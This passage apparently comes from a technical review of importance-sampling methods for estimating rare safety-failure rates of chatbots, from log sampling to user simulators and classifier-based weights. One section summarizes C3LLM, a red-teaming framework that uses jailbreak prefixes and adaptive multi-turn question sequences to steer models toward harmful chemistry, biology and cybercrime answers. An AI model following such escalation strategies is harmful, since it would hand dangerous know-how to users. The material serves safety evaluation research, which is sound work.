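*Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) removes later ratios by using *per-decision* weights, which multiply each outcome only by the ratios up to that point. The paper proves that the estimate remains unbiased, because later ratios average 1 whatever has happened before and so add noise without changing the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per turn, the effective share for a failure at turn 5 is 64% instead of 1.1%.

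Per-decision weights don't always lower the variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill gave a two-step example where the variance was 0.23 with full weights and 0.27 with per-decision weights. The estimate adds up outcomes from several steps, and dropping ratios can make those outcomes vary together more strongly. This can't happen if the tester counts only the first failure in each conversation, because then at most one turn contributes. The tester is then measuring how many conversations have at least one failure, rather than failures per turn.

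The larger limitation of per-decision weights is that they remove almost no ratios from failures that come late in a conversation. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that the variance of the per-decision estimate still grows exponentially unless the outcomes fade quickly as the process continues. Chatbot failures may instead increase as a conversation continues, as in Salmani and Lewis's long hostile conversations. For a tester who draws one history at a time and judges only the next reply, per-decision weights remove no ratios because there are no later turns.

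### Weighting a summary of the history

Another approach weights the situation that a conversation has reached and ignores the path that led there. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. In their example, a process moves around a circle of states. The recorded decision rule steps clockwise with a certain probability, and the rule of interest steps anticlockwise with the same probability. The variance of the weights for whole paths grows exponentially with path length. But both rules visit every state equally often in the long run, so the correct weight for an outcome is the ratio of the two rules' probabilities for the latest step.

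For a conversation, the state might be a short summary s containing the topic, the user's mood and whether the model has already refused. The weight becomes p(s)/q(s), the frequency of that summary in real use divided by its frequency in the test. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that this ratio equals the average full weight of all test histories with the same summary, so using it averages out part of the variation. If the ratios are exact and bounded, the variance of the total number of failures grows no faster than T², so the variance of the average failure rate per turn stays bounded however long the conversations are.

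These results hold only if the summary contains everything in the history that affects the reply. For the first imaginary chatbot, the tone of the last message is enough. Weighting by that tone halves the variance relative to direct sampling, even though the test tilts all 50 messages. For the second chatbot, the same summary gives an estimate about 22 times too high. The weight corrects for angry last messages but not for the test's excess of conversations with ten or more angry messages, and drawing more conversations doesn't reduce this error. Using the number of angry messages as the summary would remove the bias. But the full weight in this example depends only on that number, so the summary weight would equal the full weight and be no improvement on it.

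A summary reduces variance only by leaving information out. This works when the model's behaviour depends mainly on recent turns. It works least well for failures that build up over a conversation or depend on an earlier detail. In the *DailySafe* example of raw chicken on a cutting board, a summary written before the salad came up could easily omit the board.

The ratio p(s)/q(s) is also rarely known. Liu, Tang and colleagues estimate it by training a function on recorded steps. They fit the function to satisfy, as closely as possible, the condition that a state's weight equals the average, over the recorded steps that lead into it, of the previous state's weight times the ratio for that step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill note that estimates based on approximate ratios are often biased. They also found that even exact ratios don't guarantee an improvement when paths are short. In the two-step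 example, the variance with exact state ratios was 0.32, higher than with either of the other methods.

*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) keeps the product of ratios but drops those from states that hardly affect the outcome. In a conversation, these might be turns in which the user says thanks or asks for a different format. The bias equals the covariance between the dropped product and the rest of the estimate, so it is zero if the dropped turns don't affect failure. Dropping the first 49 ratios would be harmless for the first imaginary chatbot but would badly bias the estimate for the second. Cutting conversations short is cruder, and Liu, Tang and colleagues warn that it often leads to bias that is hard to control.

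### Changing only the critical moments

A tester can avoid both the long product and the bias by tilting only a few turns and leaving the rest as they are in real use. The untouched turns have a ratio of exactly 1, so the tester has nothing to drop or approximate. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per tilted turn, tilting two turns out of 50 keeps an effective share of 84%.

The clearest demonstration comes from self-driving cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues estimated how often an automated vehicle crashes in ordinary traffic. Every tenth of a second, each surrounding car in their simulator makes one of 33 manoeuvres, with probabilities the team derived from large records of real driving. The weight of a test drive, like the weight of a conversation, is a product of ratios over all time steps, so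 tilting every step would cause the same exponential growth in variance.

The method works in four steps.

1. At each time step, a criticality measure approximates the chance of a crash within about the next second.
2. If the situation isn't critical, every car behaves as in the driving records.
3. If it is critical, the program selects the most dangerous nearby car, and a neural network sets the probability that this car makes a specified hostile manoeuvre. All other cars continue to drive naturally.
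4. If the tested vehicle crashes, the crash counts with the product of the ratios from the altered steps.

Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment worth keeping. In the highway simulations, the filter classed 99.7–99.8% of time steps as uncritical, so about 20 of the more than 8,000 steps in a 25-kilometre trip at motorway speed would remain.

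On drives of 400 metres along a two-lane highway, the natural crash rate was 1.58 in 10 million. Direct sampling required 190 million drives to reach a relative error of 30% (at 90% confidence), while the altered traffic required 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic, so unequal weights reduced the speed-up roughly tenfold. The 91,000 drives contain about 290 crashes, but 30 equally weighted ones would have given the same precision. On 25-kilometre trips, the number of drives required fell from 1.7 million to 1,800, a speed-up of about 940. This is less than half the speed-up on the short drives, but the trips are more than 60 times as long, so the decline was far slower than the exponential decay in the table.

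Feng and colleagues checked the weighted results against 234 million drives in natural traffic, and the estimates agreed within their precision. At the natural crash rate, those drives include only about 37 crashes, so they support the overall rate much better than the breakdown by type of crash. The team also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 runs on one and 117 on the other. They claim a speed-up of about 100,000 times for the track tests, but they had simplified the model of surrounding traffic to make the experiment practical, so this figure doesn't carry over to realistic traffic. All the speed-ups count only test drives and leave out the computation used to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores.

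When the network being trained also generated its own training data, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Once such a network stops making a manoeuvre, it gets no more crash data from that manoeuvre to learn from, and this applies to any learned proposal. The team instead collected the data under a fixed rule that made the hostile manoeuvre with 1% probability and otherwise followed natural driving.

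Conversations may not have such clearly marked moments. Under Feng and colleagues' strict definition, a moment is uncritical if no available action changes the expected outcome. Many such moments are easy to recognise in traffic, because a car 200 metres away can't cause a collision within a second. A language model's reply can depend on the whole history, and a message from forty turns ago can affect it as directly as the latest one. In *DailySafe*, the mention of raw chicken is critical, but nothing shows this until the user proposes the salad. In the kind of gradual erosion that Salmani and Lewis observed, every hostile message may slightly shift the probability of failure, and no small set of turns accounts for the result.

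Some failures do have a recognisable critical turn. In the medical conversations of *TAF-MED*, the user announces a plan to self-treat, and a tester could make that announcement more likely while leaving the rest of the conversation natural. A wrong guess about which turns are critical wouldn't bias the estimate, because real users' behaviour would still lead to the other failures at their natural frequency. Those failures would be rare in the test and have large weights, like the ordinary failures in the two-group example. To find critical turns more systematically, a tester would need a score for how close an unfinished conversation is to failure. Splitting requires the same kind of score to choose which conversations to copy.

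Feng and colleagues could also look up the natural probability of every manoeuvre they tilted, using a model built from driving records. But a user's next message can be almost any text, and there is no comparable table of message probabilities.

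## Where the probabilities of a history come from

The tester chooses q and can usually compute it, but nobody can compute p for real conversations. However, an importance weight depends only on the ratio p(h)/q(h), which a tester can get without a formula for p by sampling from logs of real use. A tester can also replace real users with a user simulator, specify p by hand for a few variables, or train a classifier to estimate the ratio.

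### Risk-scored sampling from logs

A log of N real histories is a sample from p, so drawing each history with probability 1/N amounts to direct sampling. If the tester instead draws history i with probability qᵢ, its weight is (1/N)/qᵢ. This weight is exact even though p(h) is unknown, because the tester sets qᵢ.

1. A cheap classifier gives every logged history a risk score.
2. The tester adds a small constant, the floor, to each score and divides by the total to get qᵢ. The floor gives even a history with a score of zero some chance of selection.
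3. The tester draws m histories, the model under test writes a new reply to each, and the judge labels the replies.
4. Each failure counts as 1/(Nqᵢ). The sum of these values, divided by m, is the estimated failure rate.

Hansen and Hurwitz published this estimator in 1943 for samples in which the same item can appear more than once. For samples without repeats, Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 version divides by the probability that an item enters the sample at all. Repeated histories do little harm in a chatbot test because the model writes a new reply each time.

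Suppose a log contains a million histories, the floor is 0.01 and the tester makes 10,000 draws.

| Risk score | Histories in the log | Score plus floor | Expected draws | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.01 | 483 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 99,000 | 0.11 | 5,211 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 900,000 | 0.01 | 4,306 | 2.09 |

If the judge marks 12 failures in the top row, 2 in the middle row and none in the bottom row, the estimate is (12 × 0.0207 + 2 × 0.19)/10,000, or 6.3 in 100,000. The two failures with medium scores contribute more to the estimate than the 12 with high scores.

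Any floor above zero keeps the estimate unbiased, but with a very small floor, a single test is very unlikely to find failures that the classifier didn't anticipate. One failure in the bottom row would add 21 in 100,000 to the estimate. With a floor of 0.0001 instead, the test would draw only about 82 histories from that row, and one failure among them would add 1,100 in 100,000.

The weights correct for how the tester chose histories from the log, but not for chance in which histories the log contains. Even with unlimited replies to every logged history, a relative error of about √(ρ/(Nμ)) would remain, where ρ is the average of r(h) over the histories behind the failures. If those histories always lead to failure, ρ is 1 and the error is the same as for direct sampling with N draws. If they lead to failure 1% of the time, the error is ten times smaller. For a log of 700,000 histories and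 a failure rate of 3.7 in 100,000, the error is about 20% in the first case and 2% in the second.

Conversations missing from the log have a selection probability of zero, whatever the floor. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, business and programming traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic. They suggest that future work could estimate tail risks by sampling likely failures more often and correcting for the skew, but they haven't tested this on their logs.

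### How platforms measure rare content

Social media companies have more experience with this kind of measurement. Facebook (2019) described the *prevalence* of violating content as the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. The company estimates this share by labelling a sample of what people saw. Its engineers also released ml_sampler, a program that uses model scores to choose such samples.

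*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views that day, multiplied by its risk score plus a floor. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sample. A language model then labels the selected items. The estimated prevalence is the weighted number of violating views divided by the weighted number of all views.

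In three policy areas, samples chosen this way contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating items as samples chosen by views alone. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so readers cannot tell how rare these violations are. The error falls by less than one might expect from those ratios, because the weights are unequal.

A simulation by the same team shows both effects. It used 300,000 artificial items, of which 0.5% broke the rules, and 10,000 draws per test. Tilting by the risk score raised the violating share of the sample to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, a reduction that would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. Tilting by the fourth power of the score raised the violating share to 20% but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did, as the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the draws.

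The team also tested the effect of an outdated risk classifier. With a badly degraded score, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. The problem could be detected from the number of violating items in the sample, which fell by more than half, but not from the effective sample size over all draws, which hardly changed.

Labelling errors can do more damage than a poor risk score. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content nearly doubles the measured rate. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the same labeller would produce about a hundred false failures for every real one. A false failure in a history with a low risk score also gets a large weight. When its estimate changes unexpectedly, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the most influential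 violations to human experts.

Scoring is harder for chatbots because a reply is random and depends on the whole history, whereas a Pinterest item either breaks a rule or doesn't, whoever sees it. The classifier has to predict how the model will respond, not just whether the conversation is about something sensitive. The gains at Pinterest show that the method works in production, but not how large the gain would be for conversation histories.

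### Letting a user simulator define p

A tester without logs can define p as the behaviour of a user simulator. The simulator assigns a probability to every token it generates, so the tester can compute the probability of each message.

1. Ordinary instructions, together with a list of user profiles and goals, define p.
2. Altered instructions, such as a request to be more persistent, define q.
3. The simulator talks to the model under test under the altered instructions.
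4. The tester computes each user message's probability under both sets of instructions and multiplies the ratios.

The probabilities of the tested model's replies cancel in the importance weight, so the tester needs token probabilities only from the simulator, and these are available if the simulator is an open-weight model. Small differences in wording can make the weights unmanageable, as shown in the previous section, so it is safer to tilt only the simulated user's profile, goal or tone.

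The estimate converges to the failure rate among simulated users. How close that is to the rate among real users depends on how realistic the simulator is, not on the number of draws.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 user simulators with real users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that can stand in for private logs. They gave each simulator the goals of real users and had it talk to a fixed assistant. A language model described how the real and simulated users behaved, and the team sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters. They then measured divergence on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks, while the closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding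 and 0.411 on writing. The closest simulator on writing had been trained on WildChat.

The simulators matched real users fairly closely in what they request and what background they give, but less closely in style and in how they respond from one message to the next. If a simulator never produces some behaviour, p is zero for that behaviour, and the estimate omits any failures it causes. This omission can't be detected from the weights. Combining simulators that behave differently brought the distribution closer to real users than either one alone, which suggests using a mixture to define p.

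Other comparisons suggest that simulated users are too easy to handle. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and they lacked realistic frustration. The tested systems succeeded more often with them than with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users write longer and tidier messages, disclose more about themselves and are more easily satisfied. A safety test with such users could miss failures that depend on anger or vague requests, although neither study measured rare safety failures.

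A conversation also depends on how users react to each reply. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares users' real next messages with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed the user's position. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main GPT-based simulator pushed back after 27.1% of each.

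That simulator reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. It disputed 21% of challenges that a judge considered correct and 49% of those considered incorrect, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. A test for excessive agreement needs users who insist on a wrong belief, but this simulator pushes back most when the model has made a mistake. Two Claude simulators came close to real users in how differently they responded to challenges and endorsements, but they pushed back far too often, after 43% and 50% of challenges. Huang used language models to label the reactions, and the conversations involved clear, explicit challenges, so the exact percentages may not hold for ordinary disagreement.

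Errors in a simulated user's reactions matter more in long conversations, because each message becomes part of every later history. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tracked when simulated users revealed each part of their goal. In real conversations, 6.9% of user turns did nothing to advance the task. For most fine-tuned simulators, the figure was between 18.6% and 50.5%. For a newer one, UserLM-2.0, it was 4.3%. UserLM-2.0 also followed the course of real conversations most closely, though its verbosity still differed a good deal from real users'.

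More realistic wording doesn't guarantee more realistic behaviour. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave simulators retrieved examples. Messages became more similar to real ones for 11 of 12 models, but explicit feedback to the assistant became more accurate for only three of the ten models with complete results. Users also decide whether to continue. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulator with a fixed goal cannot decline it, so it can match how people talk and still get their decisions wrong. Those wrong decisions distort which histories reach a thirtieth turn.

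*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives a more hopeful result about weights. If the simulator's error at each turn adds relative variance of at most ε, the variance of the weight after T turns is at most (1 + ε)^T − 1. The paper estimates ε at about 0.01 for dialogues of up to six turns. If that value held for 50 turns, the effective share of the sample would be at least 61%. But the paper also reports that simulated users behaved clearly differently from users in the reference data, who refined their requests step by step at a rate of 31.7%. The rate was 12.5% to 25.0% for three kinds of simulator talking to an assistant that they had not been built on.

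### Writing down p explicitly

A tester can also choose a few variables, such as topic, mood and number of repeated requests, and assign a probability to each combination. Templates or a simulator then generate the text. If the test and the assumed deployment generate text the same way for each combination, the weight is the combination's probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. Published statistics can inform some of the deployment probabilities, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

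An explicit p makes it easy to check how much the answer depends on an assumption. In the two-group example, the model failed on 1% of risky histories, which made up 0.1% of use. If a critic believes the true share is 0.3%, the tester can recompute the contribution of risky histories without running another conversation, and it rises from 1.0 to 3.0 in 100,000. But the table may be wrong or omit a variable that matters, and more testing of the model won't correct it.

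A graph of queries can specify whole sequences. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3LLM, a framework that places statistical bounds on the risk of multi-turn conversations. The team started from 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote questions about related people or books, and the team kept 100. They linked two questions if their similarity in meaning, on a standard measure, was between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked questions were related but not near-duplicates.

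A test conversation consists of five different questions from the graph, and the model under test answers each in turn. The choice of the next question follows a *Markov process*, in which the probabilities depend only on the current state, which here includes the current question and the ones already used. C3LLM has four versions of the process.

- Random questions, each with a 20% chance of a "jailbreak" text in front of it that tries to disable the model's safeguards.
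- A path of linked questions with any endpoint.
- A path that ends on a question close to the harmful goal.
- An adaptive sequence that tends to move toward the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

For each goal and version, the team drew 50 sequences, used GPT-4o to judge the answers, and computed a 95% confidence interval for the probability of at least one catastrophic answer. On cybercrime, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 with random questions and jailbreaks was 72% to 94%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 3% to 21% with that version and about 20% to 47% with the adaptive one, so the estimated risk for the same model and questions changed considerably with the sequence distribution.

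These distributions represent strategies for extracting harmful information. Even a path with a free endpoint uses only questions written around a harmful goal, so the results are not failure rates for ordinary use. The bounds are also far too wide for rare failures, since the upper limit is 7.1% even when 50 sequences produce no failures.

C3LLM draws directly from each distribution and doesn't use importance weights, but a tester could add weights because the probabilities of the questions are explicit. Random sequences without jailbreaks can include every possible path, so a tester could reweight them to estimate the risk over paths. Reweighting paths to estimate the risk over random sequences wouldn't work, because paths never place two unlinked questions side by side. Few random sequences are paths, however. If each question had links to 20 of the other 99, only about 1 in 600 random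 sequences would be a path.

*Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for describing such distributions, including C3LLM's question graph. Writing a distribution as a program at least lets readers inspect its assumptions. Modeling deployment with such a graph would still require data on how often real users ask each question and how often they move from one to the next.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

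If the tester has examples of both real and test histories, a classifier can estimate the ratio without knowing p or q. The tester trains it on equal numbers of each, so that its output c(h) is the probability that history h came from deployment. For a perfect classifier,

c(h) = p(h) / [p(h) + q(h)],

and rearranging gives

p(h)/q(h) = c(h) / [1 − c(h)].

If the numbers of test and real histories differ, the tester multiplies the result by the number of test histories divided by the number of real ones. The model under test then replies to new test histories, and the tester counts each failure in proportion to its estimated weight.

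The classifier needs accurate probabilities, not just correct labels. If c(h) is 0.5, a mistake of 0.001 changes the weight by about 0.4%. If c(h) is 0.999, the weight is 999, and lowering c(h) to 0.998 halves it. Raising c(h) from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the weight. Most risky histories in a tilted test have a c(h) near 0, because they are common in the test and rare in real use.

The training data are also thinnest there. Suppose that 0.1% of real histories involve a user in distress. A sample of 10,000 real histories contains about ten of them, so the estimated weight has a relative error of about 1/√10, or 32%, even if the classifier recognises distress perfectly. With a million real histories, the error would be about 3%. The extra histories add little work, because the model doesn't have to reply to them and the judge doesn't have to read them. But if the real sample contains no similar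 histories, the classifier can only extrapolate.

Artificial tests may hardly overlap with real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or tests. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 99.99% of about 10,000 conversations from a set of tests for scheming. If these labels were used as a crude density-ratio classifier, about one test conversation would get a weight of roughly 9,500 and the others would get 0.054 each. That one conversation would carry about 95% of the total weight.

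Obvious cues such as exam-style questions drove many of GPT-5.2's judgments. Simulated users may leave similar cues. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a judge could nearly always tell a simulator without a persona from real users. A classifier trained on full text may therefore learn to recognise the simulator's style and give almost every test history a weight near zero, however realistic its topic and mood. The estimated failure rate would then also be near zero.

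Training the classifier only on features such as topic, mood and conversation length avoids this problem. The weight then corrects for differences in those features but not in wording. As with the summaries in the previous section, the estimate stays unbiased only if the omitted details don't affect the chance of failure, or if they occur equally often in the test and in real use among conversations with the same chosen features.

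### Persistent memory

The history includes whatever a chatbot remembers from earlier sessions, so a log of the current conversation alone omits part of the model's input. If the tester replays the log with an empty memory, the model may behave differently, and neither a floor nor an importance weight can restore the missing text. In the profile experiment of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, stored information made models agree too readily, which suggests that leaving out memory can change failure rates.

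The simplest solution is to log the memory exactly as the model received it at each turn. Random draws from this log select pairs of memory and conversation in proportion to how often they occur in real use, and the tester can score both for risk without reconstructing the earlier sessions or computing their probabilities. Some mismatch remains if an older model wrote the memory, because the new model might have stored different facts.

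A simulator needs either a realistic collection of memories or a simulation of the sessions that produced them. Tilting the choice among whole memories adds only one ratio to the importance weight, whereas tilting the user's behaviour in the earlier sessions could add ratios from months of use. An explicit distribution needs extra variables for memory and must account for how they relate to the current topic. For example, a record of self-harm probably makes a conversation about self-harm more likely, so multiplying their separate frequencies would underestimate how often they occur together.

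Public data offer little help so far. About 67% of the WildChat conversations sampled in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) had two user turns or fewer. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets with long contexts and multiple sessions. Until those exist, outside evaluators have to invent most of the memories they test.

### Who can use each method

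Developers can sample from their own logs, but, as Sheahan and Carroll note, privacy usually prevents them from sharing those logs with outside evaluators. Which method an evaluator can use therefore depends largely on whether they have access to the logs.

| Source of the ratio | What the tester needs | Who can use it | Population described by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scored logs | Logged histories and a risk classifier | Developers; outsiders only with public logs | Users in the log |
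| User simulator | A simulator with token probabilities | Anyone who can query the model under test | Simulated users |
| Explicit distribution | Probabilities for variables or queries | Anyone who can query the model under test | Users as the tester assumes them to be |
| Density-ratio classifier | Samples of real and test histories | Developers; outsiders only with public conversations | Users in the real sample, where the test overlaps with it |

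Risk-scored sampling is the strongest choice for a developer with adequate logs, because its weights are exact and the text comes from real users. A classifier is useful when the test histories come from elsewhere and the developer wants to relate them to real traffic. Outside evaluators can combine an explicit distribution over topics and moods with a simulator that writes the messages. A developer could improve such a test by publishing how often each combination of topic and mood occurs in its logs, without releasing any conversations.

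## Experiments that reweight and check against known rates

The most direct way to check a weighted estimate is to compare it with a *reference rate*, a failure rate measured independently. Good reference rates are scarce because measuring one usually takes the huge number of direct draws that importance sampling is meant to avoid. Researchers have therefore worked with events for which they could obtain one: single words, short pieces of code, and harmful replies that occur at least once in 10,000 tries.

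Nearly all of these experiments keep the prompt fixed and tilt the distribution of replies. The probability p is then the probability that the tested model assigns to a reply, which can be calculated exactly. Testers who sample conversation histories rarely know p this accurately, so the experiments test importance sampling under favourable conditions.

### Tilting the inputs of small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports an early comparison, using models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the only randomness was in the input, a string of 21 to 34 tokens. Each input token was drawn independently from a fixed distribution, such as the frequencies of English words or of Python code. The event was the model choosing one particular *target token*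 next.

Wu and Hilton got reference rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight such distributions. They picked 256 target tokens in each case, with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, in which even the most common target would appear less than once on average.

Of the two proposal distributions tested, one raised the probability of each input token according to how strongly that token, on average, pushed the model toward the target. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it could favour combinations of tokens. Both beat *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of that distribution lies where the model would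 produce the target. This method doesn't search for an input that produces the target. Its simplest version, based on a normal distribution, was barely better than making the same guess for every token.

The proposal that samples tokens independently did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones, where Wu and Hilton believe interactions between tokens matter more. Similarly, a tester who tilts the distribution of each conversation turn separately could get poor estimates if failures depend on a particular combination of turns.

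The reference rates are least precise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs about four times in a sample of 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 50%. The reported accuracy also includes a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted to the known rates of other tokens, separately for each method and input distribution. A tester with no reference rates couldn't make that correction.

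Importance sampling also works only if a search can find the failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No practical search would find an input with a given hash, so a weighted estimate would be zero. Yet the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random.

Later experiments moved from a single token to a whole reply, written with ordinary randomness, and tilted the reply instead of the input.

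### Tilting replies to harmful requests

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each of 313 harmful requests. They tested five open-weight models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. For each request, they drew 1,000 replies from a less safe version of the model and weighted the harmful ones. They compared the resulting estimate with the share of harmful replies among 10,000 direct draws, and the same language model judged both sets of replies. The weighted estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling and reached a given accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

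Whole replies bring back the problem of long products. A reply of 300 tokens has a weight made of 300 ratios. If the log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier example of conversation turns, the effective share of the sample is about 2 in a trillion. As mentioned earlier, Angell's team limits this by switching back to the target model partway through the reply. If the switch comes after k tokens, the weight reduces to

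p(first k tokens) / q(first k tokens).

With k = 10, the effective share in the same example is 41%.

The switch helps little with replies that start harmlessly and turn harmful later. For every model, the settings the team chose in its pilot run gave a lower error than a range of fixed intervention strengths.

The reference rates limit what this comparison can establish. Angell and colleagues left out every request for which the 10,000 direct draws contained no harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, this excluded 82% of the requests, leaving only about 56 of the 313.

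Leaving these requests out also biases the remaining reference rates upward. Suppose a request has a true rate of 1 in 100,000. About nine in ten samples of 10,000 draws contain no failure, so the request drops out of the comparison. In the other samples, the reference rate is at least 1 in 10,000, so a perfect weighted estimate would look at least ten times too low. A sample of this size also can't confirm the much smaller rates the paper reports, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

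The team ran a similar test with leading questions that weren't harmful in themselves, 20 for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and 20 for made-up facts. On two models, weighted draws were at least as accurate as direct draws at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

An experiment with reworded requests provides more convincing evidence. A language model rewrote 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards, and the team estimated a rate for every version. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 9 in 10 million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewrite. For each of 100 requests, the team then drew 100 ordinary replies to the original and 100 to the worst rewrite. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the originals produced at least one harmful reply, compared with 61% of the rewrites, which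 shows that the weighted estimates had identified riskier wordings.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

An accurate reference rate for harmful replies is hard to get, because the only direct way to measure it is to generate complete replies and count the harmful ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses simpler events with much more accurate reference rates, mainly the appearance of a given token anywhere in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens.

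At each position, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers added up the target token's probabilities at every position up to and including its first appearance, or at all positions if it never appeared, and averaged this sum over about a million ordinary texts. The average is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, and every text contributes to it. For an event with a probability of 4 in a billion, the relative error was 0.7%. Counting occurrences would take about 25 billion texts to reach a relative error of 10%. This shortcut has no equivalent for events that only a judge can recognise.

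The study covers 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Each event has its own trained proposal. The main accuracy standard requires 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference.

For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, direct sampling from GPT-2 Small would need 77 to 92 million texts to meet this standard. The trained proposals needed about 250 to 1,100. Training takes far more computation than those draws, since each proposal requires 38,400 texts to train. Even with training included, computing time fell by a factor of about 1,750 for texts of 10 tokens, 1,660 for 30 and 949 for 50. The reduction stayed above 800-fold when the researchers tightened the standard to a factor of about three.

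The method thus kept much of its advantage as the output grew fivefold. The paper's claim about long inputs, that a fixed prompt adds no ratios to the weight, rests on algebra. Its experiments used only two short prompts, "Once upon a time" and "Tell me a story", so it remains open whether training would find an equally good proposal when the reply depends on thousands of words of earlier conversation. The method needed more draws with a larger model. For 10-token texts, Gemma-2 required about 1,445, four times as many as GPT-2 Small.

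The gains were also smaller for events that can happen in more ways. The table compares events in which three words must appear in a 10-token text from GPT-2 Small, either in a fixed order or in any order.

| Words | Order | Probability | Reduction in draws | Reduction in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, people | Fixed | 1.0 in 10,000 | 113 times | 0.4 times (a loss) |
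| the, was, people | Any | 5.1 in 10,000 | 15 times | 0.09 times (a loss) |
| the, was, connect | Fixed | 1.3 in a million | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| the, was, connect | Any | 3.7 in a million | 196 times | 11 times |

Three words can appear in six orders, and the proposal has to make all six more common by similar factors. The events with a fixed order are also rarer, which explains part of the difference. For the more common events in the table, training a proposal takes more compute than direct sampling.

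Being within a factor of ten is a loose standard. For tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, the researchers also tried 128 draws per estimate after training. The error bound that held for 95% of estimates averaged a factor of about 15. That is precise enough to tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million, but not to show whether a new model fails twice as often as the old one.

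The paper also explains why squared relative error, a common measure, can reward a bad estimator. The squared relative error of an estimate that is too low can never exceed 1, while the average for direct sampling is about 1/(nμ), where n is the number of draws and μ is the true probability. With 128 draws and a probability of 1 in 10 billion, that average is about 78 million, so an estimator that always returned zero would seem 78 million times better than direct sampling. Similarly, in the experiments, one token with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion had the worst estimates, mostly too low, but the largest apparent improvement. The researchers therefore measure error as the factor by which an estimate is too high or too low, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

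### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

The events in the previous study were easy to specify in advance, but a safety test has to deal with failures that nobody has described. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of what can go wrong.

The researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to write secure code. Each test repeats a fixed prompt that asks for a short piece of code, and a program checks whether the code is insecure. One prompt asks for code that compares two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time such a test takes can leak information about the secret.

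Each test uses two versions of the model, one with more security training than the other. ALE places them on a scale α, with the version that had more security training at −1 and the other at 0. Proposals with higher values of α fail more often.

1. Draw some replies at many points on the scale and measure how far each proposal has moved from the version at 0. This requires no judge.
2. From these measurements, choose a point, the *anchor*, just before the failure rate seems to level off.
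3. Draw 1,024 new replies at the anchor and have the judge label them.
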